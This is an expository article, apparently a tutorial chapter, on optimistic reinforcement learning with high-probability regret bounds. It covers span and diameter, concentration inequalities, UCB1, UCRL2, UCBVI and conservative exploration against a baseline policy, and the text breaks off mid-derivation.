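# Optimistic reinforcement learning with high-probability guarantees, and how it keeps a learner above a baseline

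## What does it mean to learn well in an unknown decision process?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions in an environment whose workings the learner does not know beforehand. The learner acts, receives a reward, observes where the action has led, and acts again. It must earn reward while still finding out which actions give good rewards, so it has to try uncertain actions, some of which will be bad. Optimistic algorithms keep a confidence set, which contains all the models of the environment that fit the data so far at a chosen error probability, and act as if the most favourable of those models were true. For such algorithms, one can prove a limit on the reward lost during learning that holds with high probability. A learner can also use the least favourable models in the set to check, before trying something new, that its performance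 will stay close to that of a policy already in use.

### The model

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with $S$ states and $A$ actions. When the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a random reward with mean $r(s,a)$, and the process moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner knows the possible states and actions but neither $r$ nor $p$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to each state.

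The calculations that follow all use a machine with two states. In state 1 the machine is running, and at each step it earns a reward of 1 and breaks down with probability 0.1. In state 2 it is broken, and at each step it earns 0 and is repaired with probability 0.5. For now, each state has only one action.

### Two objectives

Suppose first that the process resets to a starting state after every $H$ steps. Each such stretch is an episode, and the value $V$ of a policy is its expected total reward over one episode. The best achievable value follows from a recursion, the Bellman equation, on the number $n$ of steps left:

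$$V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=0.$$

The optimal value of an episode is $V_H$ at the starting state. The same recursion gives the value of a fixed policy if the policy's action replaces the maximum over actions. For the machine, one remaining step is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Two remaining steps are worth 1.9 and 0.5, and three are worth 2.76 and 1.2.

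Suppose the broken machine can also run at half capacity during the repair, which earns a reward of 0.5 per step, but the repair then succeeds with probability only 0.1. With one step left, half capacity is the better choice because there are no later rewards to lose. Backward recursion shows that it stays better with up to four steps left, and that the full repair is better with five or more. Dai (2022) points out in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* that with a finite horizon, the best action can depend on the time left as well as on the state. A policy for fixed-length episodes therefore consists of a separate rule for each number of steps left.

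Many processes never reset. A factory does not return to its January state every few weeks, and total reward over an endless run is infinite for almost any policy, good or bad. The natural objective is then the gain, the long-run average reward per step:

$$g^\pi=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big].$$

With full repairs, breakdowns and repairs must balance in the long run. If the machine runs a fraction $x$ of the time, then $0.1x=0.5(1-x)$, so $x=5/6$, and since only running pays, the gain is $5/6$ as well. (Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, is a common alternative. Jaksch and colleagues note that only a finite number of steps matters there, which makes it resemble the fixed-length case.)

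The gain leaves out something a learner needs to know, namely how good it is to be in one state rather than another. That is the job of the bias $h^\pi(s)$, the expected sum of all future differences between the reward and the gain when the process starts in $s$. (Where the process cycles with a fixed period, the sum needs averaging before it converges.) Gain and bias together satisfy the average-reward version of the Bellman equation. For the best policy it reads

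$$g^*+h^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h^*(s')\Big].$$

Adding a constant to every $h^*(s)$ leaves this equation unchanged, so only differences in bias matter. With full repairs, the equation for state 2 is $5/6+h(2)=0.5\,h(1)+0.5\,h(2)$, which gives $h(1)-h(2)=5/3$. Over the whole future, then, a running machine is worth $5/3$ more than a broken one. In the fixed-length calculation with full repairs throughout, the value of starting in state 1 exceeds that of starting in state 2 by 1, then 1.4, then 1.56, and the difference approaches the same $5/3$ as the episode lengthens.

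### Span and diameter

The span $\mathrm{sp}(h)$ is the largest bias minus the smallest, here $5/3$. It measures how much the starting state can matter in terms of reward. Another way to measure the difficulty of a process looks only at travel times. The diameter $D$, which Jaksch and colleagues introduced, is the expected number of steps between the hardest pair of states under the policy that makes the trip fastest:

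$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big].$$

The machine takes 2 steps on average to get from state 2 to state 1, and 10 to get from state 1 to state 2. The diameter is therefore 10, six times the span, and it comes entirely from the undesirable transition to state 2. This gap can be made arbitrarily large. If the machine breaks down only once in a thousand steps, the diameter rises to 1,000 while the span stays just below 2.

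For the best policy the span can never be the larger of the two when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The argument, from Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, is short. Start in the worse state, walk to the better one, and behave optimally from there. Compared with having started in the better state, this forfeits at most the walking time, and each step of optimal behaviour is worth $g^*$ on average. Hence

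$$h^*(s_2)-h^*(s_1)\le g^*\times(\text{expected steps from } s_1 \text{ to } s_2),$$

whichever policy does the walking. For the machine the bound is $5/6\times 2=5/3$, which is exact because the trip from the broken to the running state earns nothing. Only the time needed to reach the best state enters, and Bartlett and Tewari call the worst case of that the one-way diameter. It is 2 here. In a two-state example of their own, one state pays the maximum forever and has no exit, so that $D$ is infinite, and yet the span is finite and can be as small as one likes.

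Large gaps between the diameter and the bias also occur in ordinary engineering problems. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) studies how to set a processor's speed as jobs with deadlines queue up. With $S$ states, the diameter $D$ grows at least in proportion to $S^{S-2}$, which is a hundred million at ten states, because the system almost never reaches a full queue. The bias changes between neighbouring queue lengths by an amount that grows only logarithmically with queue length. A guarantee that scales with $D$ is nearly useless for this system, although standard learning algorithms often work well on queues in practice.

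The discussion so far concerns the bias of an optimal policy. A mediocre policy may take much longer routes than necessary, so its bias can have a span well above $D$. For an arbitrary fixed policy, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds the span by twice the range of the rewards times the diameter of that policy, which measures travel times under the policy itself. This matters when a learner has to guarantee a minimum performance for policies it does not yet know to be good. In that setting, the worst-case diameter, which is the same travel time under the slowest policy, replaces $D$.

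### Which processes allow learning at all

A learner cannot have a useful guarantee if one unlucky experiment can permanently ruin its prospects. Theorists therefore restrict the class of processes, and what they can prove depends on how much they restrict it.

The strongest common assumption is that the process is ergodic, meaning that under every policy, each state is reachable from every other, so no policy can get stuck. The machine is ergodic as described, but it would not be if the operator could choose never to repair it, because a policy that made this choice would stay in state 2 forever.

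That second machine is still communicating, which requires only that for each pair of states, *some* policy leads from one to the other. Communicating processes have a finite diameter, and their optimal gain is the same from every starting state. A bad policy may get stuck, but a learner can recover from any mistake if it finds a policy that leads back.

A weakly communicating process has a communicating part and may also have states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. This class still excludes processes with separate regions, each of which the learner could stay in forever. Suppose the running machine has a safe mode in which it never fails and a risky mode that can destroy it beyond repair. The optimal gain is then 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, and a learner that cannot tell the modes apart may destroy the machine by trying the wrong one. Bartlett and Tewari observe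 that guarantees relative to the best policy are impossible in general for such processes unless one changes the criterion.

Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) argue in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* that the communication assumption rarely holds in practice, because designers tend to list states that cannot occur. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the usual state space contains every combination of position and velocity. But the car cannot be moving right at the left edge of the track, since it would have had to gather speed from beyond the edge. In the Atari game Breakout, a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of moves from an intact wall produces it. A single unreachable state makes $D$ infinite. Fruit and colleagues add that fixed-length episodes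 avoid this problem, because exploration then concerns only what the learner can reach within the known horizon.

### Regret

Regret is the reward a learner loses relative to always following the best policy. With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, all starting in the same state $s$, and policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$,

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*(s)-V^{\pi_k}(s)\big).$$

Without resets, after $T$ steps,

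$$\text{Regret}(T)=T g^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t.$$

The first definition compares expected values of policies, while the second uses the rewards the learner actually received and so depends partly on luck. $Tg^*$ is still a fair benchmark because, as Jaksch and colleagues point out, even an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the process can expect to beat it by no more than a quantity of order $D$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per step stays constant, but if it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, that loss shrinks to zero.

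Regret, as defined above, compares the learner's reward with what the best policy would have earned along the path that policy would have taken, so it includes the reward a learner loses by ending up in worse states. Some earlier work instead measured losses along the learner's own path, as how much better an optimal policy would have done from each state the learner visited. Jaksch and colleagues object that, in an extreme case where only immediate reward counts, a learner can score perfectly on this measure and still never move to the states where the good rewards are.

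How much does one bad action cost, then? Talebi and Maillard (2018), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs*, write the sub-optimality gap of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$r(s,a^*)-r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a^*)-p(s'\mid s,a)\big)h^*(s'),$$

where $a^*$ is the optimal action. The first difference is the loss in the current step, and the sum is the loss from landing in worse states. Running the broken machine at half capacity gains 0.5 at once. It also lowers the chance of a repair by 0.4, and a repaired machine is worth $5/3$ more, so the later loss is $2/3$. On balance each use costs $1/6$. A learner that looks only at immediate reward would take this action every time and end up with a gain of $3/4$ instead of $5/6$.

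The expected regret is the sum of the gaps of all the actions taken, apart from a difference in bias between the first and last states that never exceeds the span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) calls this sum the pseudo-regret. In a multi-armed bandit, which is an MDP with a single state, the second part of the gap is zero and a mistake loses reward only on the step where it is made. In a general MDP, a bad action may take the learner into a poor region, and Jaksch and colleagues describe how it can need up to $D$ steps to get back. A reset would end the damage after at most $H$ steps.

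### Why a policy needs time

The bias also puts a price on changing one's mind. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that a policy followed for $t$ steps from state $s$ earns in expectation

$$t\,g^\pi+h^\pi(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[h^\pi(s_{t+1})\big],$$

which lies within one span of $t\,g^\pi$. Over a thousand steps a span of $5/3$ hardly shows. Over one step it can swallow the entire reward, and a learner that switches policy at every step may pay it every time.

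Suppose there are two rooms, where staying put earns 1 and crossing to the other room earns 0. The policy "go to room A and stay" has gain 1, and so does "go to room B and stay". A learner that alternates between these policies at every step, starting with the one that sends it across, crosses every time and earns nothing, although both policies are optimal. New data can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal policies at any moment, so average-reward algorithms commit to one policy for a whole stretch, called a phase here and an episode in the papers. With fixed-length episodes, the learner can change policy between episodes without this loss, because the reset puts every new policy in its proper starting state.

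### Kinds of guarantee

A bound $B$ on regret can hold with high probability or in expectation. A high-probability bound means that, for any process in the permitted class, the regret is at most $B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is an error probability fixed in advance. A bound on expected regret limits only the average over all runs of the algorithm on the same process, so individual runs can still have much larger regret. For example, expected regret is 100 if a run has a 1% chance of a regret of 10,000 and otherwise has none.

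A high-probability bound on regret is easy to convert into a bound on expected regret. Regret cannot exceed $T$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound $B$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ implies an expected regret of at most $B+\delta T$, and choosing $\delta$ near $1/T$ keeps the extra term near 1. Jaksch and colleagues do essentially this, with $\delta=1/(3T)$, to derive a bound on expected regret that grows only logarithmically in $T$ but becomes large when the second-best gain is close to the best. Converting a bound on expected regret into a high-probability bound gives a much weaker guarantee, as the example with the bad run shows.

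A Bayesian bound also averages over processes. It assumes that the process is drawn from a probability distribution, called the prior, and limits the expected regret over that draw. Such bounds are common for posterior sampling, an alternative to optimism in which the learner repeatedly draws a model from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The average regret can be low even if the regret is very high on a process that is rare under the prior. The prior can also make the bound itself useless. Fruit and colleagues examine two Bayesian bounds that grow with the largest bias span of any process the prior can produce. They show with a simple example that this largest span is very likely infinite for most continuous priors, including standard uninformative ones.

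### Starting from a policy that already works

Regret compares a learner only with the best policy, but people who run real systems usually have another standard. Garcelon and colleagues use the example of a manager who decides each month how many items to order for a store with room for six, facing random demand and paying for both orders and storage. An ordering rule with a target stock of four is already in place. Its gain is 0.565 against an optimal 0.603, so keeping it forever loses about 6% of the achievable reward, and its regret grows by 0.038 every month. A learning algorithm would eventually do better, but first it would try order quantities far worse than the existing rule's. A guarantee that the total regret is small after 70,000 months does not help a manager who has to answer for the first year. The existing rule is a baseline policy $\pi_b$, meaning a policy that performs acceptably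 and that the learner must not fall far below at any time. Checking the reward of the next order is not enough to ensure this, for the same reason that half capacity was a bad choice for the broken machine. An order can look safe this month and leave the store with a stock from which even the old rule takes a while to recover.

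## How does data become a guarantee that holds with high probability?

A learner that wants to rule out a bad order before placing it has only its own records, which contain the rewards and next states it observed for each state and action. After $n$ visits to a pair $(s,a)$, the learner can compute the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the fraction $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ of visits that led to each next state $s'$. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that such an average is far from the true value, so the learner can construct an interval or set around the estimate that contains the true value with a stated probability.

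### Estimating rewards

The simplest of these tools is Hoeffding's inequality. If the $n$ rewards are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then

$$P\big(|\hat r-r|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the radius of a confidence interval around the average:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

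For an error probability $\delta$ of 0.001, the radius is about 0.195 after 100 samples and 0.0195 after 10,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. Reducing the error probability requires much less extra data. Cutting $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.0001 increases the radius after 100 samples only from 0.195 to 0.223.

Hoeffding's inequality uses nothing about the rewards except their range, so an action that pays almost the same every time gets as wide an interval as one that pays 0 or 1 at random. Bennett's inequality is tighter when the variance is small, but the learner does not know the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance $V_n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

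$$r-\hat r\le\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Their proof combines Bennett's inequality with a bound on how far the true standard deviation can exceed the sample standard deviation, and assigns half of the error probability to each. The same method is still used for objects more complicated than rewards, for instance in *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026).

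Having to estimate the variance as well makes the empirical Bernstein bound weak on small samples. For rewards with a sample standard deviation of 0.1 and a two-sided interval at error probability 0.001, its radius after 100 samples is 0.236, larger than Hoeffding's 0.195. After 10,000 samples it is 0.0060, less than a third of Hoeffding's. In the tests in *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021), the empirical Bernstein bound became the tighter of the two at about 600 observations, though that number depends on the variance.

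### Estimating transitions

For a next-state distribution the learner has to estimate $S$ probabilities at once. A common measure of the total error is the L1 distance $\|\hat p-p\|_1$, the sum of the absolute errors, which can never exceed 2. Jaksch and colleagues use a bound by Weissman and colleagues from 2003:

$$P\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\varepsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

This bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance is twice the largest error in the estimated probability of any group of states. For a fixed group, each visit either leads to a state in the group or does not, so the estimate is an average of zeros and ones, and the one-sided Hoeffding inequality applies with $\varepsilon/2$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The empty and full groups have no error, which leaves $2^S-2$ groups. The probability that at least one of these has an error of at least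 $\varepsilon/2$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities.

With an error probability of 0.001, an L1 radius of 0.4 takes 109 visits for three states and 953 for 100 states. Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the radius depends on all $S$ states even if an action can lead to only two of them, because those two are not known in advance. They bound each transition probability separately. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, bound the probability of every group of next states. The gain is largest for a next state that has never occurred. Its sample variance is zero, so its largest plausible probability shrinks like $1/n$, whereas the L1 set may still allow it a probability of order $\sqrt{S/n}$.

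### An upper and a lower bound from the same set

Suppose the estimated transitions for some action are $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the L1 radius is 0.4, and the three next states are worth 10, 4 and 0. The expected next-state value depends on which distribution in the set is the true one:

| | Distribution | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.2 |
| Most favourable | (0.7, 0.3, 0.0) | 8.2 |
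| Least favourable | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4.2 |

Moving a probability of 0.2 uses the whole radius, because one state loses 0.2 and another gains it. Jaksch and colleagues find the most favourable distribution with a procedure they credit to Strehl and Littman. It adds half the radius to the best state and takes the same amount from the others, starting with the worst. With a radius of 0.6, the best state would gain 0.3. The worst state has only 0.2, so the other 0.1 would come from the middle state, and the result would be $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ with a value of 8.8. The same procedure with the states in reverse order finds the least favourable distribution.

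If the true distribution lies in the set, then its expected value lies between 4.2 and 8.2. Using both limits does not increase the probability of error, because both hold whenever the true distribution is in the set. Optimistic planning uses the upper limit, and tests against a baseline policy use the lower one.

The L1 set is wider than this calculation needs, because it covers every possible assignment of values to states. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) instead applies a concentration inequality directly to the expected next-state value under the optimal policy, which is a single number however many states there are. If values lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives this number a confidence radius of 1.87 after 109 visits, while the L1 set allows an error of 2.0 with three states and 5.9 with 100. The inequality can be applied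 this way because the optimal values, although unknown, are fixed before any data arrive. The values that the learner computes depend on the data, so the analysis has to handle them separately. UCBVI, the paper's algorithm for fixed-length episodes, relies on this direct bound on the expected value.

### When the algorithm chooses its own data

Each inequality so far concerns one state-action pair and a number of samples fixed in advance. But a learner has many pairs, and how often it visits each one depends on what it has seen, which can bias the averages. Suppose an action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner tries it once, stops if it gets 0, and otherwise tries it once more. Its final average is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the expected estimate is 0.375, although the true mean is 0.5.

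To get round this, we can treat the outcomes of each pair as a list written in advance, with each visit revealing the next entry. The learner decides how far down the list to read but cannot change its entries. If the average of the first $n$ entries is accurate for *every* $n$, the estimate is accurate no matter how the learner decides when to stop.

The union bound lets us require that all the intervals hold at once. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In a run of 10,000 steps with 100 state-action pairs, there are a million combinations of pair and visit count. If each reward interval has an error probability of $10^{-9}$, then all of them hold together with probability at least 0.999. The radius after 100 samples rises from 0.195 to 0.327, an increase of only about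 two-thirds, because it depends on the error probability only through a logarithm.

In a run with no fixed end, the error probabilities have to shrink over time so that their sum stays finite. Jaksch and colleagues add up the failure probabilities over visit counts and state-action pairs, and find that the true model lies outside the confidence set of time $t$ with probability below $\delta/(15t^6)$. Summed over all $t$, this is less than $0.07\,\delta$. The good event is that the true model lies in every confidence set the algorithm uses. A proof can assume that this event holds, but its guarantee then doesn't cover the remaining cases, which have total probability at most $\delta$.

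The constants around the logarithm matter in practice. With three states, two actions and $\delta=0.001$, the formula of Jaksch and colleagues at step 10,000 requires about 4,600 visits to a pair for an L1 radius of 0.4, compared with 109 for a single fixed test. Most of the increase comes from simplifying the inequality they start from, which requires only about 980 visits. Until the pair has 184 visits, the radius exceeds 2 and the set contains every distribution.

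Bourel and colleagues blame such loose intervals for the long initial stretch in which optimistic algorithms learn almost nothing. Their remedy includes inequalities that hold for all sample sizes at once. For a single mean at error probability 0.001, a union bound over the first 10,000 sample counts gives a radius of 0.290 after 100 samples. The time-uniform inequality gives about 0.22 and holds for any number of samples. Related techniques also sharpen the empirical Bernstein bound. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) traces the newer versions to Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that a nonnegative process with no upward drift ever exceeds a given level.

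### The argument for optimism

A learner should act on the upper limit of its intervals instead of the estimate because underestimates are harder to correct than overestimates. When the learner overestimates an action, it chooses that action and the new data correct the mistake. But it may never again choose an action it underestimates, so no new data correct that mistake. Acting on the upper limit makes underestimation unlikely.

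In a bandit, which has a single state, the argument takes a few lines. Let action $a$ have true mean $r(a)$ and an interval of radius $c(a)$ around its average, and let $a^*$ be the best action. The learner picks the action with the highest upper limit $\hat r(a)+c(a)$. On the good event,

$$r(a^*)\le\hat r(a^*)+c(a^*)\le\hat r(a)+c(a)\le r(a)+2c(a).$$

The outer steps hold because the intervals are correct, and the middle one holds because the learner preferred $a$. The loss $r(a^*)-r(a)$ is therefore at most $2c(a)$, and $c(a)$ shrinks every time the learner picks $a$. For example, a learner might choose between two actions with means 0.6 and 0.5 for 10,000 steps, with $\delta=0.001$. It can pick the worse action only while that action's $c(a)$ is at least 0.05. With Hoeffding intervals and a union bound, this happens at most about 3,500 times, for a total expected loss of at most about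 350, compared with 1,000 for always choosing the worse action.

A limit that does not depend on the gap between the actions comes from adding up the radii. After $n$ picks the radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ picks is at most $2\sqrt N$. If each interval has error probability $\delta'$, the total for $A$ actions and $T$ steps is at most

$$A+2\sqrt{2AT\ln(2/\delta')}.$$

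The term $A$ pays for trying each action once. The loss per step therefore tends to zero even if the gaps are tiny.

The best-known algorithm of this form is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. It tries each action once and from then on picks the one with the largest

$$\hat r(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $n(a)$ the number of earlier picks. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a fixed count this upper limit falls below the true mean with probability at most $t^{-4}$. Since $\ln t$ keeps growing, the upper limit of a neglected action slowly rises until the learner tries it again. The guarantee concerns expected regret. Cesa-Bianchi, in lecture slides titled *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives it as at most $(8A/\Delta)\ln T+5A$ after $T$ steps, where $\Delta$ is the gap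 between the best mean and the second best. For two actions with a gap of 0.1, this comes to about 1,850 after 100,000 steps, against 10,000 for always choosing the worse action.

### What changes with states

With several states, the learner cannot rank actions one at a time, because the worth of an action depends on where it leads and on what the learner does there. It has to choose a whole policy. Optimism now means searching over all policies and over all models in the confidence set for the combination with the highest value $\tilde V$. On the good event the true model is one of the candidates, so $\tilde V$ is at least the optimal value $V^*$. If $\pi$ is the chosen policy and $V^\pi$ is its true value, then

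$$V^*-V^\pi\le\tilde V-V^\pi.$$

The loss in an episode is again at most the amount by which the learner overestimated its own choice. Applying the Bellman equation step by step splits this overestimate into contributions from the pairs along the way:

$$\tilde V-V^\pi=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)+\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\tilde V_{H-t}(s')\Big)\Big].$$

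Here $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ belong to the optimistic model, and $\tilde V_{H-t}$ is the value in that model with $H-t$ steps left. The expectation is over the states that $\pi$ visits in the *true* process. Errors therefore reduce reward only at pairs that the policy reaches, and each visit to such a pair adds a sample that shrinks the error. In the three-state example, one visit contributes at most the distance between the two limits, $8.2-4.2=4$, plus the error in the reward.

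States also make it hard to collect data, since a learner can sample an action only after reaching the state where it is available. Azar and colleagues note that exploring with occasional random actions, a common method, may take exponentially long to find a good policy. For example, a corridor might have 20 rooms, each with one door leading onward and one leading back to the start, and a reward only at the far end. A learner that chooses doors at random until it finds the reward has a $2^{-20}$ chance of reaching it on each attempt, less than one in a million. An optimistic learner gives a high value to any door it has not tried and plans a route to it through the rooms it knows. If it knows that each door always leads to the same place, it makes at most 20 wrong turns.

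Computing $\tilde V$ is harder than adding a term to an average, and the method depends on whether the process resets. Without resets, the gain replaces the value, and the span of the bias limits the loss from an error in the estimated transition probabilities.

### Where the idea came from

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample one at a time from several populations, such as medical treatments or manufacturing processes, to maximise the expected sum of the observations. Bourel and colleagues trace the optimistic principle to that paper. Lai and Robbins showed that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of samples, and that no strategy that performs well on all such problems can do better. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) presents this lower bound alongside UCB-type strategies. Lai later developed simpler rules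 based on upper confidence bounds in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. These early guarantees were asymptotic, and UCB1 later provided one that holds after any number of steps.

Burnetas and Katehakis applied the idea to processes with many states in 1997. According to Jaksch and colleagues, their policies choose actions optimistically but use confidence bounds only for the estimates in the current state, and the guarantee is asymptotic and requires an ergodic process. In 2002, Kearns and Singh published E³ and Brafman and Tennenholtz published R-MAX, both with guarantees that hold after a finite number of steps. Both algorithms distinguish pairs they have visited often enough from those they have not. R-MAX assumes that a pair leads to the maximum reward until its visit count reaches a threshold, then drops that assumption entirely. Comparing these guarantees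 with their own, Jaksch and colleagues note that the algorithms need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ steps to bring the average loss per step down to $\varepsilon$, which translates into regret of order $T^{2/3}$ at best. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 after a million steps, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt T$. Both algorithms also take as input a measure of how quickly the optimal policy's average reward settles down, which a learner would not normally know.

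Model-based interval estimation, by Strehl and Littman, replaced the threshold with confidence intervals that narrow gradually, and used them to compute an optimistic policy for discounted rewards. A variant adds an exploration bonus to the estimated reward instead of searching over models. UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues, extended the confidence sets to average reward, and UCBVI refined the bonus for fixed-length episodes.

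### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling draws a model from the learner's beliefs, and that model's optimal value may be lower than the true one, so the inequality $V^*\le\tilde V$ can fail in any given episode. If the true process was drawn from the prior, however, then given the data so far, the true and sampled models have the same distribution and therefore the same expected optimal value. This equality replaces the good event in the proof, but it yields only a Bayesian guarantee.

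In experiments, posterior sampling has often done better than optimism, and Bourel and colleagues cite reports that it significantly outperformed UCRL2. In their own experiments, tighter intervals shortened UCRL2's unproductive initial stretch by about a factor of ten, which suggests that loose intervals explain much of its weakness. In 2017, Agrawal and Jia obtained a bound for any fixed process by drawing several models and using the most favourable, which is again a form of optimism. Azar and colleagues quoted that bound as growing like $\sqrt S$. By 2020, Bourel and colleagues were quoting a corrected version that grows like $S$ and holds only for $T\ge S^4A^3$, which is at least 1.25 million steps with ten states and five actions. Posterior sampling has a further drawback for a learner that must stay above a baseline, because a single draw gives no lower limit on what a policy will earn.

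## How does optimism work when every episode has a fixed length?

With fixed-length episodes, the learner can avoid searching for the best combination of a policy and a plausible model. UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, plans in the estimated model alone and adds an exploration bonus to the reward of every state-action pair. If the bonuses are large enough, the computed values are upper bounds on the optimal ones. Planning this way takes about as much computation as planning in a known process.

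### The algorithm

Before each episode, the learner estimates $\hat p$ from all the transitions it has seen and computes values backwards from the end of the episode. With $n$ steps left,

$$\tilde Q_n(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\ \tilde Q_n^{\text{prev}}(s,a),\ r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{n-1}(s')+b_n(s,a)\Big\},$$

$$\tilde V_n(s)=\max_a\tilde Q_n(s,a),\qquad \tilde V_0(s)=0.$$

Here $b_n$ is the bonus and $\tilde Q_n^{\text{prev}}$ is the result from the previous episode. A state-action pair the learner has never tried gets the value $H$, the largest total reward possible in an episode. During the episode the learner takes the action with the largest $\tilde Q_n$ in each state, and afterwards it adds the $H$ new transitions to its data. Azar and colleagues assume the learner knows the rewards. If it doesn't, it needs a second bonus for the error in the estimated rewards.

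This is the ordinary Bellman recursion, apart from the bonus and the two caps. It also passes the bonuses back to earlier steps, so a learner in the corridor of 20 rooms plans a route to an untried door. UCBVI needs only upper bounds for this. Its conservative version, which has to stay above a baseline, also computes lower bounds.

The paper gives two bonuses. The simpler one comes from Hoeffding's inequality and depends only on the number of visits $N$ to the pair:

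$$b=\frac{7HL}{\sqrt N},\qquad L=\ln\frac{5SAT}{\delta}.$$

The other comes from Bernstein's inequality and is smaller where the value of the next state varies little:

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{8L\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\tilde V_{n-1})}{N}}+\frac{14HL}{3N}+\sqrt{\frac8N\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\min\Big\{\frac{100^2H^3S^2AL^2}{N_{n-1}(s')},\,H^2\Big\}}.$$

$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}$ is the variance of the next state's value under $\hat p$, and $N_{n-1}(s')$ is the number of earlier episodes that were in $s'$ with $n-1$ steps left. The first two terms form an empirical Bernstein bound. The third corrects for using the variance of $\tilde V$, which the learner can compute, in place of the variance of the unknown $V^*$.

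The constants are large. With three states, three actions, 100,000 episodes of ten steps and $\delta=0.001$, $L$ is about 24.5. The Hoeffding bonus then exceeds 10, the maximum total reward in an episode, until a state-action pair has about 29,500 visits. Until then, the learner treats the pair as if it had never tried it. A much smaller bonus would still give an upper bound on the optimal value. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over pairs, steps and visit counts gives a radius of about $36/\sqrt N$, which drops below 10 after 13 visits.

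The Bernstein bonus drops below 10 after 150 to 280 visits, depending on the variance. Most of its improvement over the published Hoeffding bonus comes from smaller constants, since even with the largest possible variance the bonus falls below 10 within 280 visits. The third term doesn't start to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt N$ until some next state has more than 1.6 billion visits at the same step.

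### The proof, with the Hoeffding bonus

The proof first shows that $\tilde V_n\ge V^*_n$ for every $n$, by induction on the number of steps left. Both are zero at the end of the episode. If the inequality holds with $n-1$ steps left, then

$$r+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\tilde V_{n-1}(s')+b\ \ge\ r+\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V^*_{n-1}(s')+b\ \ge\ r+\sum_{s'}p(s')V^*_{n-1}(s').$$

The last expression is the optimal value of the pair. The second inequality holds on the good event, where the bonus is at least as large as the error that $\hat p$ causes in the expected value of $V^*_{n-1}$. The two caps preserve optimism because neither can be below the optimal value.

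The regret of an episode is therefore at most $\tilde V_H-V_H^{\pi}$ at the starting state, where $\pi$ is the policy for that episode. With $n$ steps left, this overestimate is at most

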